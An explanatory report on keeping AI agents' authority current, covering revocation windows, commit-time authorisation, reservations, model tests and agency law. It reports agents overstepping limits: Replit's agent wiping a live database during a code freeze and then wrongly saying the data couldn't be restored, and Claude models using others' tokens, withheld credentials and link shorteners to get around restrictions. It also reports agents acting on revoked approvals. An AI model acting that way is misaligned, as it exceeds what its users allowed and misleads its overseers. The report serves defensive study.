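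A separately written checker agreed with the results in all 17 cases. Zhu and Wang then made 44 altered records of the tests and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering. In one, an agent appeared to send a message after the epoch ended, when it was no longer allowed to. The checker rejected all 44 because it rechecked whether the recorded events followed the rules.

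These results are good evidence that the software follows the design, but much weaker evidence that banks and agent companies could run it, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the expected outcomes and didn't connect any outside service. Each real service would need to list its unfinished work, put up a barrier and issue receipts. The cancellation messages in MCP and A2A provide none of these.

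Some services can't supply evidence that their work has stopped. Two outside services might send Ana identical replies even though one still has a payment waiting. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can reliably distinguish such cases if a service offers neither a complete list of its work nor an enforceable barrier. The verifier should then answer "cannot tell", and that answer may never change. A service missing from the verifier's list of services is more dangerous, because the verifier may answer "stopped" without knowing the service exists. Ana can therefore rely on the answer only if that list is complete.

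The answer "stopped" also doesn't mean that an earlier payment has been undone. If the bank accepted the £480 payment before its barrier went up, the verifier can still return "stopped" once it has the receipt and has confirmed that the order can't cause a second payment. Acme still gets the money, and Ana has to ask for a refund to get it back.

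## Checking authority at the moment an action takes effect

Ana wouldn't need a refund from Acme if the bank had refused the payment, and whether it refuses can depend on when it checks her authority. Suppose the bank also requires her approval for each invoice. On Wednesday at 10:11 the assistant looks up her approval for invoice 1043, finds it valid and starts preparing the £480 payment. At 10:12 Ana withdraws the approval. At 10:13 the assistant submits the payment. The payee, amount and invoice haven't changed, so a bank that checks only those will pay.

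### The gap between checking and acting

A "time of check to time of use" flaw occurs when a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that runs with administrator rights. The program checks whether the user may write to a file, then opens that file by name. If an attacker replaces the file between these two steps with a link to a file the user has no right to change, the program overwrites that second file.

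Agents tend to leave a longer gap between checking and acting than ordinary programs do, because the model has to read the result of one step before it chooses the next. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 simulated banking, travel and office tasks and judged that 56 relied on something the agent had read earlier that could have changed since. In one set of tests, the check and the action were 1.7 seconds apart on average. Combining the two calls into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

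Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten agents that operate a web browser on pages that changed after the agent read them but before it acted. In one test, the user wants a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has read it. All ten agents failed at least one kind of test. The researchers then added a program that watches the page and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortened the period in which a change could go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but it can't eliminate that period, because browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an agent decides.

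MITRE says that shortening the gap between the check and the action makes an attack harder but "will not fix the problem". To close the gap, the system has to check and act in one indivisible step. Few researchers have studied the problem in agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) put only 2 of 39 papers on the security of agents' actions in this category.

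### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorisation. At the moment a service makes an effect permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that effect. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | What the service checks | Ana's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | Ana approved £480 to Acme for invoice 1043 and hasn't withdrawn it |
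| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The invoice is still the version she saw |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first has finished | Her business partner has finished reviewing the invoice |
| Binding | The request matches what the approval covers | The payee's account, amount and invoice number are the same |
| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled the assistant's session |

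The service's policy always requires a grant and a binding, and can also require the other three parts. Several systems may hold the facts. The bank might record Ana's approval while her accounting software tracks versions of the invoice. Each system signs a claim about its own facts, and the policy lists which system to trust for each part.

Let c be the exact effect, and let a justification J consist of a grant g, premises P, dependencies O, a binding b and an eligibility claim e. The service evaluates this formula in the state of the world at the moment of the effect:

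Valid(J, c) = Complete(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The first three conditions require that J has every part the policy asks for, that each claim comes from a trusted source, and that all the claims belong to the same justification. The other five are the checks in the table. If 𝒞 is the set of justifications that accompany the request, the service may act when

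Authorised(c) = there is a J in 𝒞 for which Valid(J, c) is true

One valid justification is enough, so Ben's separate approval of the same payment would still count after Ana withdraws hers.

This rule builds on a model in which an agent holds its grants as leases. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) specifies which changes to an agent or its task leave a grant valid. For example, a grant might lapse when the agent gains a new tool or moves from testing software to releasing it, even if the next action is harmless. According to Santos-Grueiro, Zhang and Zhang's model already required one live lease to cover everything an action does. Commit-time authorisation also relies on facts held by other systems, which makes it possible to mix up justifications.

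### An approval that nobody gave

Santos-Grueiro explains the mix-up with a support ticket whose version number rises with each edit. An agent wants to change the ticket's status. The owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, making it version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version. Later the owner revokes approval 4 but not approval 3.

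| | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the owner revoked it | Yes, it was for version 8 |
| Claims pooled from both | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

Neither approval allows the change. But suppose the service checks separately whether there is a live approval and whether there is a claim that names the current version. Both checks pass, and the service changes the ticket even though no live approval covers version 8. This can happen without any forgery, by accident, when a program collects current claims one at a time.

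The rule requires a single justification that supplies every part, so it is not enough to check that each part has some justification. To enforce the rule, each system signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The pooled claims carry two different identifiers, so they fail the Coherent condition.

Ana could have the same problem. Suppose she approves an invoice charging £480 for 40 parts. Acme then sends a new version that charges £480 for 36 parts. She approves that too, then withdraws the second approval but forgets about the first. A bank that pooled the claims would pay £480 for 36 parts.

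Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in constructed test cases, not in products. In one test case, a checker without the identifier comparison applied a change that the full checker refused.

### Checking and acting in one step

If the bank keeps Ana's approvals and her payments in the same database, it can check and pay in one transaction, a group of operations that the database treats as indivisible. The bank locks the relevant records, checks that her approval still justifies the payment, records the payment and releases the lock. If Ana's request to withdraw her approval arrives before the bank takes the lock, the bank refuses the payment. If the request arrives while the bank holds the lock, it has to wait until the bank has made the payment, which she still approved when the bank checked.

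Santos-Grueiro built a program called CommitGate that gathers the claims and selects a complete justification before the request reaches the service. Ana could withdraw her approval after this first check, so the service checks again inside the transaction. The service can also gather the claims and select the justification itself, and in the tests, services that did so were equally safe.

In tests on three small services, each defence faced 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised changes. Rechecking the resource just before acting stopped only 3 of the unauthorised ones. Checking the full justification inside the transaction stopped all 12. Every defence let the 12 authorised changes through.

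### When two organisations hold the facts

The bank can lock its own records, but not an approval stored by another company. Suppose Ana's accounting provider stores her approvals. The bank could ask the provider whether an approval is still valid, but Ana could withdraw it after the provider replies and before the payment is made.

For this case, Santos-Grueiro uses a single-use reservation:

1. The accounting provider checks the justification and issues a signed reservation. It names the exact payment, the version of the invoice, an expiry time and a number that nobody will use again.
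2. The assistant takes the reservation to the bank.
3. In one transaction, the bank checks the reservation, marks its number as used and makes the payment.
4. If anybody presents the reservation again, the bank refuses it.

The study compared this with simpler defences, using one service for approvals and another for tickets. The ticket itself stayed the same throughout, and only the approval changed:

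| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Check the ticket's version while writing | Change applied | Change applied |
| Agent's software rereads both services before sending | Change refused | Change applied |
| Final recheck, separate from the write | Change refused | Change applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Change refused | Change refused |

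Each result was the same in all 15 runs. But in these tests, the owner always withdrew the approval before the approval service issued the reservation. A reservation that has already gone out is a new copy of a past decision, and it stays valid until it expires. If it lasts τ seconds and each organisation's clock is accurate to within ε seconds, then

time from issue to payment ≤ τ + 2ε

If a reservation lasts ten seconds and clocks are accurate to a tenth of a second, the bank might pay up to 10.2 seconds after the provider issues the reservation, even if Ana withdraws her approval in the first second. In a separate test with simulated time, a reservation issued at tick 10 was due to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the service still accepted the reservation at tick 12.

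A shorter reservation reduces this risk but may expire before the agent can use it. When 16 programs sent requests at once, each for a different record, about 96% finished within a 100-millisecond limit and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted, because the first change gave the record a new version number and the other reservations still referred to the old one. Ana's approval should therefore depend on the version of the invoice. If it depended on the state of her whole account, every unrelated payment would cancel it.

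Compared with a simpler checker that also used reservations, CommitGate added 0.17–0.63 milliseconds to the first check on average, and less than 1 millisecond to a complete process that took 47–57 milliseconds. These figures don't include the time taken by the reservations themselves. In one desktop run, the simpler checker took about 26 milliseconds to issue a reservation, but both this delay and the one CommitGate added are negligible for a bank payment.

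### Where the last chance to revoke falls

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) puts the cut-off at the final service, which checks for revocation even when a permit hasn't expired. The prototype took a median of 7.17 milliseconds to prepare, check and carry out an action. The revocation check closes the window that a reservation leaves open, but the final service needs trusted, current revocation records. The software also doesn't check every fact by default. When Santos-Grueiro ran it on the ticket example, it refused a revoked permit but accepted one for version 7 after the ticket had moved to version 8. The developer using it would have to add the version check.

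*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes two possible cut-offs for revocation. A revocation that arrives before the system admits a request always blocks it. If the revocation arrives later, the request normally goes ahead, but an operator can add a second check immediately before the action takes effect.

The bank may have to pay through an outside company whose database it doesn't control. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) handles this by recording the payment as submitted in the same database transaction that checks the authority. If Ana revokes the authority before that transaction, no payment request is sent. If she revokes it afterwards, the system gives the agent no further authority but doesn't recall the request already sent.

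That request may also get no reply. AID-Guard then keeps the approval locked until the outcome is known, so that the assistant can't start a second payment while the first might still go through. It allows a replacement only if there is evidence that the first request had no effect and a block that stops that request from arriving late. In 210 trials with the payment company Stripe, every outcome matched the researchers' predictions. But if nobody can establish what happened to the first payment, the approval stays locked and Acme may have to wait.

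*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives two options for an irreversible action. A trusted intermediary can check the permit, mark it as used and carry out the action in one transaction. Otherwise, the recipient must redeem the permit first and then perform an action that is safe to repeat, such as a payment with a unique serial number, like Ana's single-use instruction.

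### Approvals in existing products

To find out whether such failures happen outside the laboratory, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws that a vendor has since fixed. They cover the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw.

In 5 of the 17 cases, something changed between the approval and the action. For example, a user approved running a script, and somebody rewrote the script before it ran. In another case, the owner tightened the policy while an approved action waited in a queue, and the action still ran.

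In the other 12, nothing changed, and the approval had never covered what the product did. One product showed the user a command but hid some of its details. Another took approval for a command in one folder as approval to run it in a different folder. Several involved saved approvals like those that "always allow" creates. The product needed to compare the exact action with the approval. Checking again that the approval was still in force wouldn't have caught any of these cases.

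The advisories show that both kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, and the collection includes only flaws that somebody found, fixed and published.

The gap also exists in software that developers use to build agents. LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit both run an approved action without looking up the approval again. In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro altered the approval or another relevant fact while LangChain was waiting to run an approved action. LangChain applied all 28 changes that the actions called for, although none was still authorized. It applied none of them when the check was added. Even a perfectly careful model couldn't have prevented the unauthorized changes, because it had no turn between the alteration and the action.

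An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In five runs, a model sent two changes to a ticket in one message, and the approver approved both for version 7 of the ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. Without the added check, LangChain applied the second change in all five runs; with it, the change was blocked in all five.

### How models respond to changed authority

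When a model gets another turn, it might notice the change and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks in which an agent had to read a record, prepare a change and write it. The instructions allowed the write only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

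The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorised. Each combination had 36 runs, except those with Claude Fable 5, whose provider refused some requests as possible cybersecurity misuse.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
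| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

When nothing signalled that an approval had changed, every model usually went ahead. Often the model couldn't have known, because its tools didn't show whether the approval was still valid. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the model could have used its tools to find the change. Each model still completed between 8 and 13 of those 14 runs without authority, except Fable, which did so in 6 of 11.

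Sending a notice that permission had been withdrawn almost solved the problem for the three strongest models. It worked less well for Qwen, mainly because Qwen often sent the final change together with the preparation step, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the model used it, and only GPT did so reliably. A bank that wants agents to respect withdrawn permission should therefore send them a notice, not just provide a page where they can check.

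Even with an explicit warning, the models judged poorly in a more artificial test. They saw a result showing whether the action was still valid, then had to commit or abort without checking anything further. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid actions. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Sonnet committed none of the invalid actions and fewer than half of the valid ones. In real work, an agent could usually check again before giving up.

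Standard tests of agents may not detect the problem. τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests, such as returning an item. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks and revoked the agent's permission just before its first change to the customer's records. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet went ahead in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave them full credit each time. Qwen finished one, also with full credit. The scorer checks only whether the database ends up in the right state, so a developer who trained or chose an agent by this score would have no reason to prefer one that respected a revocation.

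In the coding tests, each agent had to fix a bug in Requests, a Python library, then test the fix and publish it. The owner revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the release service checked only the state of the code, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of their combined runs, with code that passed its tests. When the service also checked the permission in the same step as publishing, all 12 attempts to publish to production failed. In 11, the agent published to staging instead, which had its own approval, and in the other it stopped. The instructions had told agents to use staging if they lost permission for production, so this shows that they can follow a stated fallback after a refusal, but not whether they would find one themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their results provide little evidence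 about revocation.

Agents can also act on old rules stored in their own memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems that keep what an agent has learned from one session to the next. They gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement, such as an old rule that one reviewer could approve a software release and a new rule that forbade it. In two of the setups, the system returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first.

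With those two setups, nine models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. Telling them to ignore outdated policies reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. When the system removed revoked policies before the model read them, the unsafe actions stopped. One of the two setups had this filter switched off, although the product normally uses it, so 43.1% isn't the failure rate of these products as sold. But the comparison shows that a model can't follow a revocation if its memory presents the old rule and the new one as equally valid.

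### What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved several properties of commit-time authorisation and checked the proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. In the mathematical model, every effect has a complete, valid justification at the moment the service applies it. A reservation works at most once, only for the effect it names, and only within the time limit given above. If the policy requires a premise, the approval behind each effect is live and was given for the current version of the record.

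These guarantees hold only if every payment goes through the service that performs the check, and the check and the payment happen as one step. If Ana's assistant can also pay by logging in as her through a browser, that route needs the same protection. The systems that sign claims must also be trustworthy and never use the same identifier for two justifications, because claims pooled from both could then pass as a single justification.

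The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the software that ran in the tests, and they leave out crashes and policy changes. The two prototypes that used reservations also don't fully meet the proofs' assumption about how systems issue claims, so the guarantee that an approval matches the current version doesn't extend to those prototypes.

The policy must also list every fact that matters. Results from a similar system show how important this is. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested 10,302 proposed actions, of which 4,403 became invalid after an initial check. Relying on the initial check alone let all 4,403 through. Checking the action and its authority again at the end stopped all of them and still allowed all 5,899 valid actions.

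Shu then tried the system on 2,560 attacks that Zheng and Yang had written to test CONTINUITY. Some of these involved facts that Shu's system doesn't track, such as where a piece of data came from, and 25% of the attacks succeeded. CONTINUITY stopped them all, which is expected because its designers wrote the attacks. Shu's version of Santos-Grueiro's method let through 44.5%, although Santos-Grueiro objects that Shu's version used a different policy and final service.

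In Ana's case, the missing fact would be the broken parts, unless the bank's policy required her to confirm each delivery.

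## When a valid credential no longer matches what the principal wants

If the bank's policy leaves out the broken parts, even a perfect check at the last moment will approve the payment to Acme. The check compares the request with Ana's grant, and what she wants can differ from the grant in either direction:

| | Ana wants the payment | Ana doesn't want the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The credential allows it | £480 for parts that arrived in good order | £480 for the broken parts, before she has revoked anything |
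| The credential doesn't allow it | £505 for the June invoice, after a late fee | £480 to a stranger's account, on a forged invoice |

The bank handles the good parts and the forged invoice correctly. It blocks the £505 payment, which costs Ana a delay and perhaps another fee, but she can fix that by saying yes. It pays for the broken parts, and she may not find out until the money has gone. (Acme may even be entitled to keep it, under a legal doctrine called apparent authority.)

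An assistant that is sure Ana wants the £505 payment may also look for another way to make it. If it finds a broader token in a settings file and uses it, the bank will accept the token even though Ana hasn't decided to make the payment.

### Why the grant and the wish differ

| Cause | Example | What could prevent the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The scope is wider than its purpose | Ana meant invoices for parts, but the token also lets the assistant buy a £450 service contract from Acme | A narrower permission |
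| She changes her mind | She finds a cheaper supplier | A revocation that arrives in time |
| The facts change | The parts arrive broken, and she hasn't heard yet | A condition on delivery, which the bank checks when it pays |
| Nobody considered the situation | Acme's owner dies and his heirs dispute who runs the firm | Somebody who notices and asks |

Revocation helps only once Ana knows she has something to revoke. The facts changed on Wednesday when the lorry was unloaded, but she would still have said yes to the payment until she heard about it. An assistant that had read the delivery report would have had information she lacked, but it could only have predicted her decision.

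Permission can also rest on an assumption that was never true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environment to the open internet. The permission to attack made sense only if the targets were fake. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Such failures therefore seem rare, although an earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four.

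### Who can notice

The bank's payment system has the token, the request and the bank's own records. It can detect a second payment of the same invoice, but it has no delivery report or access to Ana's messages. Ana knows what she wants but isn't watching each payment, because she delegated that work to the assistant. The assistant may have her original instruction, the invoice and her complaint to Acme, so it is often the only party that could notice in time that a payment no longer matches what she wants.

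But it has to interpret all this text. South points out that a button click leaves a clear record of what the user agreed to, whereas with a scanned invoice or a voice command the agent must work out how much authority the user meant to give. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user wants one bug fixed and Claude sees others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. For Ana's assistant, that would mean mentioning the late fee without paying it.

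Some products add a separate check before an agent acts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that have such a check and let users write their own rules. A separate checker is less biased than the agent toward finishing the task, but it can catch a mismatch between the credential and what the user wants only if it receives the text that reveals the mismatch.

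### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, spent several days building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission. But the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

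The agent had valid access to the database for this project. (PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.) Lemkin's freeze withdrew part of that authority, but only in the conversation. No issuer recorded the withdrawal, and the database could not check for it, so the freeze depended on the agent obeying it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation protects users who don't think to declare a freeze. The planning mode is closer to what Lemkin wanted, because software enforces what had been only an instruction.

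A current model would probably respect a freeze more reliably, since a plain notice stopped the strongest models almost every time in Santos-Grueiro's tests. But those notices arrived just before the action, and an instruction from the start of a long session may have dropped out of the model's context by the time it matters.

### Credentials that agents came across

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on how the model behaved in testing, describes two cases from inside the company. In one, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but it had no login for that user. It found an access token that it knew belonged to somebody else and used it. In the other, the model was supposed to look something up in an internal knowledge base. It found a token for Slack, the messaging service, on the computer and used it to question a company bot under the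 user's name.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld, including some for messaging and for storing source code.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the Mythos card, gives rates from Anthropic's monitoring. The model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses), and permission escalation involving subagents was equally rare. These categories include more than the use of found credentials, so the rate for that alone may be lower. But 0.01% of a million completions is 100, and an agent may need hundreds of completions for one task.

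Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds cases from October. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, though some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

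In the GitHub case, the model was trying to submit a code change, as the user wanted. But the user couldn't give permission to use another person's token, and the model couldn't infer that permission from the user's wishes, however well it understood them.

### Information and authority

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent decide from a source that can grant it authority. In their example, a user permits an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner company. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and the agent can rely on this because the user has already permitted that recipient. A document the agent retrieves then asks it to copy in Bob. Adding him would expand the user's grant, so it needs approval from somebody entitled to give it.

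A source can therefore be reliable without having any authority. Ana's accounting software may record exactly what she owes Acme, but it can't raise her £500 ceiling. Restricting the answers a source may give doesn't remove the need for authority. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source only for a "yes" or "no" on whether a draft may leave the organisation. A "yes" can release confidential data, so the system still has to check whether the source is allowed to decide.

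A user can also give a source limited authority in advance. For example, a user might allow an agent to follow instructions in a manager's task list, provided the instructions stay within a fixed set of actions. Those instructions then have authority because of the user's earlier grant.

It isn't always clear whether a piece of information settles a choice or expands the grant. If Ana says "pay the usual suppliers", the assistant might check last year's payments to see whom she means. That search interprets her words, but it also determines whom her grant covers. A fraudster who got one small invoice paid last year might now count as a usual supplier. The bank can avoid this by showing Ana the list of names before it issues the credential.

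### Approvals that another agent passes on

Suppose the assistant receives the message "Ana has approved £505 for invoice 1043" from another agent. How much weight it should give the message depends partly on who sent it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out these roles for Claude:

| Sender and recipient | How the recipient should treat the message |
|---|---|
| The payment agent, to the assistant that started it | As information |
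| The assistant, to the payment agent it started | As an instruction from a principal |
| Acme's agent, to Ana's assistant | As information from an outsider, whose instructions it needn't follow |

An agent that starts other agents acts as their operator or user, so they can take instructions from it. It treats what they send back as information rather than as instructions, so a subagent can't gain authority by reporting that somebody has given it more.

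The assistant's own message to the payment agent is harder to judge. It is an instruction, but the assistant can't pass on authority that it doesn't have. Under the constitution, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) similarly can't give their users more trust than they have themselves. The payment agent should therefore treat the claim about £505 as a report that Ana approved it, rather than as her approval. If the assistant misunderstood her, repeating the claim to more agents won't correct the mistake.

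Under the constitution, Claude should also be more cautious about messages that unlock behaviour than about messages that restrict it. If a user's message includes text that claims to come from the operator and tells Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would also avoid swearing if the user asked. By the same reasoning, if the payment agent reports that Ana wants to stop paying Acme, the assistant can pause those payments immediately. But if the agent reports that she has raised the limit, the assistant should check with her or against the bank's record of approvals.

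OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that runs from OpenAI through developers to users. The October 2025 version gave text in tool outputs no authority by default. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the chain of command and explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A relayed approval is context of this kind, so it is evidence of what Ana wants, while the chain of command determines whose instructions count.

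In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A relayed approval can easily be one of these cases, for instance if it is plausible but the assistant can't reach Ana before the invoice falls due.

Approvals can also lose their limits as agents summarize them for one another. "Ana approved £505 for invoice 1043" might become "Ana approved the late fee" in one agent's summary and "Ana accepts late fees" in the next. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original evidence and recording which decisions its source may influence. The agents could pass along the serial number of Ana's approval so that the bank can look up exactly what she agreed to.

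### A rule that judgement may only narrow authority

One way to handle all these cases is a rule that an agent's reading of its principal's intent may narrow its authority but never widen it. If G is the set of actions the principal has authorised, and I is the set of actions the agent believes the principal wants now, then the agent may take only actions that belong to both:

allowed = G ∩ I

The payment for broken parts is in G but not in I, so the assistant holds it back. The £505 payment is in I but not in G, so the assistant has to ask Ana. If she says yes, the payment is added to G and the assistant can make it. A token the assistant finds in a file changes what the bank will accept, but it doesn't change G.

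The main argument for the rule is that it limits the damage from mistakes. Because G ∩ I can never be larger than G, no error about Ana's wishes can take the assistant beyond what she authorised. An attacker who controls everything the assistant reads could stop it from paying, or get it to make an unwanted payment within the grant, but couldn't make it exceed the grant. If judgement could also add actions, text that misled the model about Ana's wishes could expand what the assistant was allowed to do. This protection depends on the model following the rule, so the credential should still enforce as much of G as it can.

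The rule also keeps decisions about authority with people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a related argument about goals. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result.

But the rule can do harm in an emergency. Suppose that at 3 a.m. the assistant sees a thief emptying Ana's account. Its own token only lets it pay Acme, but a shared folder contains an administrator's password that would let it freeze the account. The rule forbids the assistant from using that password, so the money may be gone by morning.

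The assistant can still call Ana and alert the bank, since reporting a theft doesn't require her credentials. She could also have given it permission in advance to freeze the account, which is fairly safe because she can reverse a freeze. Anthropic's constitution contains an advance exception of this kind, under which Claude should by default give basic safety information or refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever an operator's instructions. In some emergencies that nobody foresaw, following the rule will still lead to financial loss or worse. But the rule also stops an attacker from using a forged fraud alert to get the assistant to use the administrator's password. That seems a good trade for a payment assistant, but it would be harder to defend for an agent that controls medical equipment.

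Another objection is that agents will refuse or ask too often. Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe, and they list unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the faults they want Claude to avoid. The rule doesn't require the assistant to be certain, however. It can weigh the cost of asking against the loss it might prevent. Let p be the chance that Ana doesn't want a payment, L the loss if it goes through, q the chance that she would catch the problem if asked, and c the cost of interrupting her. Asking is worthwhile when

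p × q × L > c

Suppose the loss is £480 and an interruption costs her £2 worth of time. If she always reads carefully (q = 1), the assistant should ask whenever p is above about 0.4%. If she is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers (q = 0.136), the threshold rises to about 3%. For a file edit she can undo in seconds, L is so small that the assistant should almost never ask. An agent that can estimate p reasonably well therefore need not ask many questions under this rule. GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned valid actions in Santos-Grueiro's tests, which suggests that models may not be good at estimating p yet.

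The assistant can also be more cautious than Ana intends. Suppose she writes "hold off on Acme for now", meaning new orders, and the assistant stops paying invoices that she owes. She may then be charged a late fee, or Acme may stop delivering. The best remedy is for the assistant to report every refusal. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be open about any part of a task it isn't doing, even if it doesn't give its reasons. If the assistant tells Ana on Wednesday that it is holding two invoices, she can correct it the same day. If it doesn't tell her, she might not find out until Acme complains.

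An agent may also mistake choosing a milder action for "narrowing". Under the rule, the assistant may leave out actions that Ana authorised, but may not substitute others. It may not pay half the invoice, because Ana never authorised part payments and Acme might take one as a sign that she accepts the goods. Cancelling a standing order is also a new action that needs its own permission. Even leaving something out can be risky halfway through a job. An agent that stops while moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun, so a grant for such work should include permission to restore the original.

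Finally, Ana may be wrong. If she approves the £480 payment because she thinks the parts are fine, but the assistant has read in the delivery report that they are damaged, it should tell her before it pays. If she knows about the damage and wants to pay anyway, perhaps to keep a good supplier, that is her decision. Askell and Carlsmith similarly write that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes.

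Pressure from somebody else is harder to deal with. A caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud team persuades Ana to raise her limit to £5,000 and move the money to a "safe account". Her approval is genuine, so the payment is now in G. The assistant may doubt that her approval reflects what she really wants, and the rule allows it to pause, explain why and suggest that she ring the number on her bank card. If she insists, the rule gives it little reason to keep refusing, because she has now said twice what she wants. It might still decline openly because the payment is likely to harm her, but it would then be judging her welfare, not her intent. It also can't lock her account or ring her business partner without authority. She could have given it that authority beforehand, or asked the bank to hold any payment to a new account for a day.

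## How the law treats authority that has been withdrawn

Ana withdraws the assistant's grant at 10:12 on Wednesday, but the bank still pays Acme £480 at 10:30. An engineer would attribute the payment to the staleness window, but somebody still has to bear the loss. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem with human agents, such as a dismissed clerk who keeps ordering goods from suppliers who haven't heard about his dismissal. Their rules are easiest to follow if we first imagine that Ana employs a human bookkeeper instead of the assistant.

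### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out the US rules. It isn't a statute, but American courts often rely on it. The bookkeeper has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what Ana has said or done that she wants him to act that way. He has apparent authority if someone else, such as the bank or Acme, reasonably believes that he may act for her, and that belief traces back to her conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that the two differ in whose belief matters, the agent's or the third party's. English law draws the same basic distinction.

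Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, gave the reason for the second rule in an 1891 article that Barnes (2021) quotes. A principal who employs an agent leads the public to think the agent has certain powers. If Ana arranged the bookkeeper's access at the bank and told Acme to send him its invoices, she created that impression, and it is up to her to correct it.

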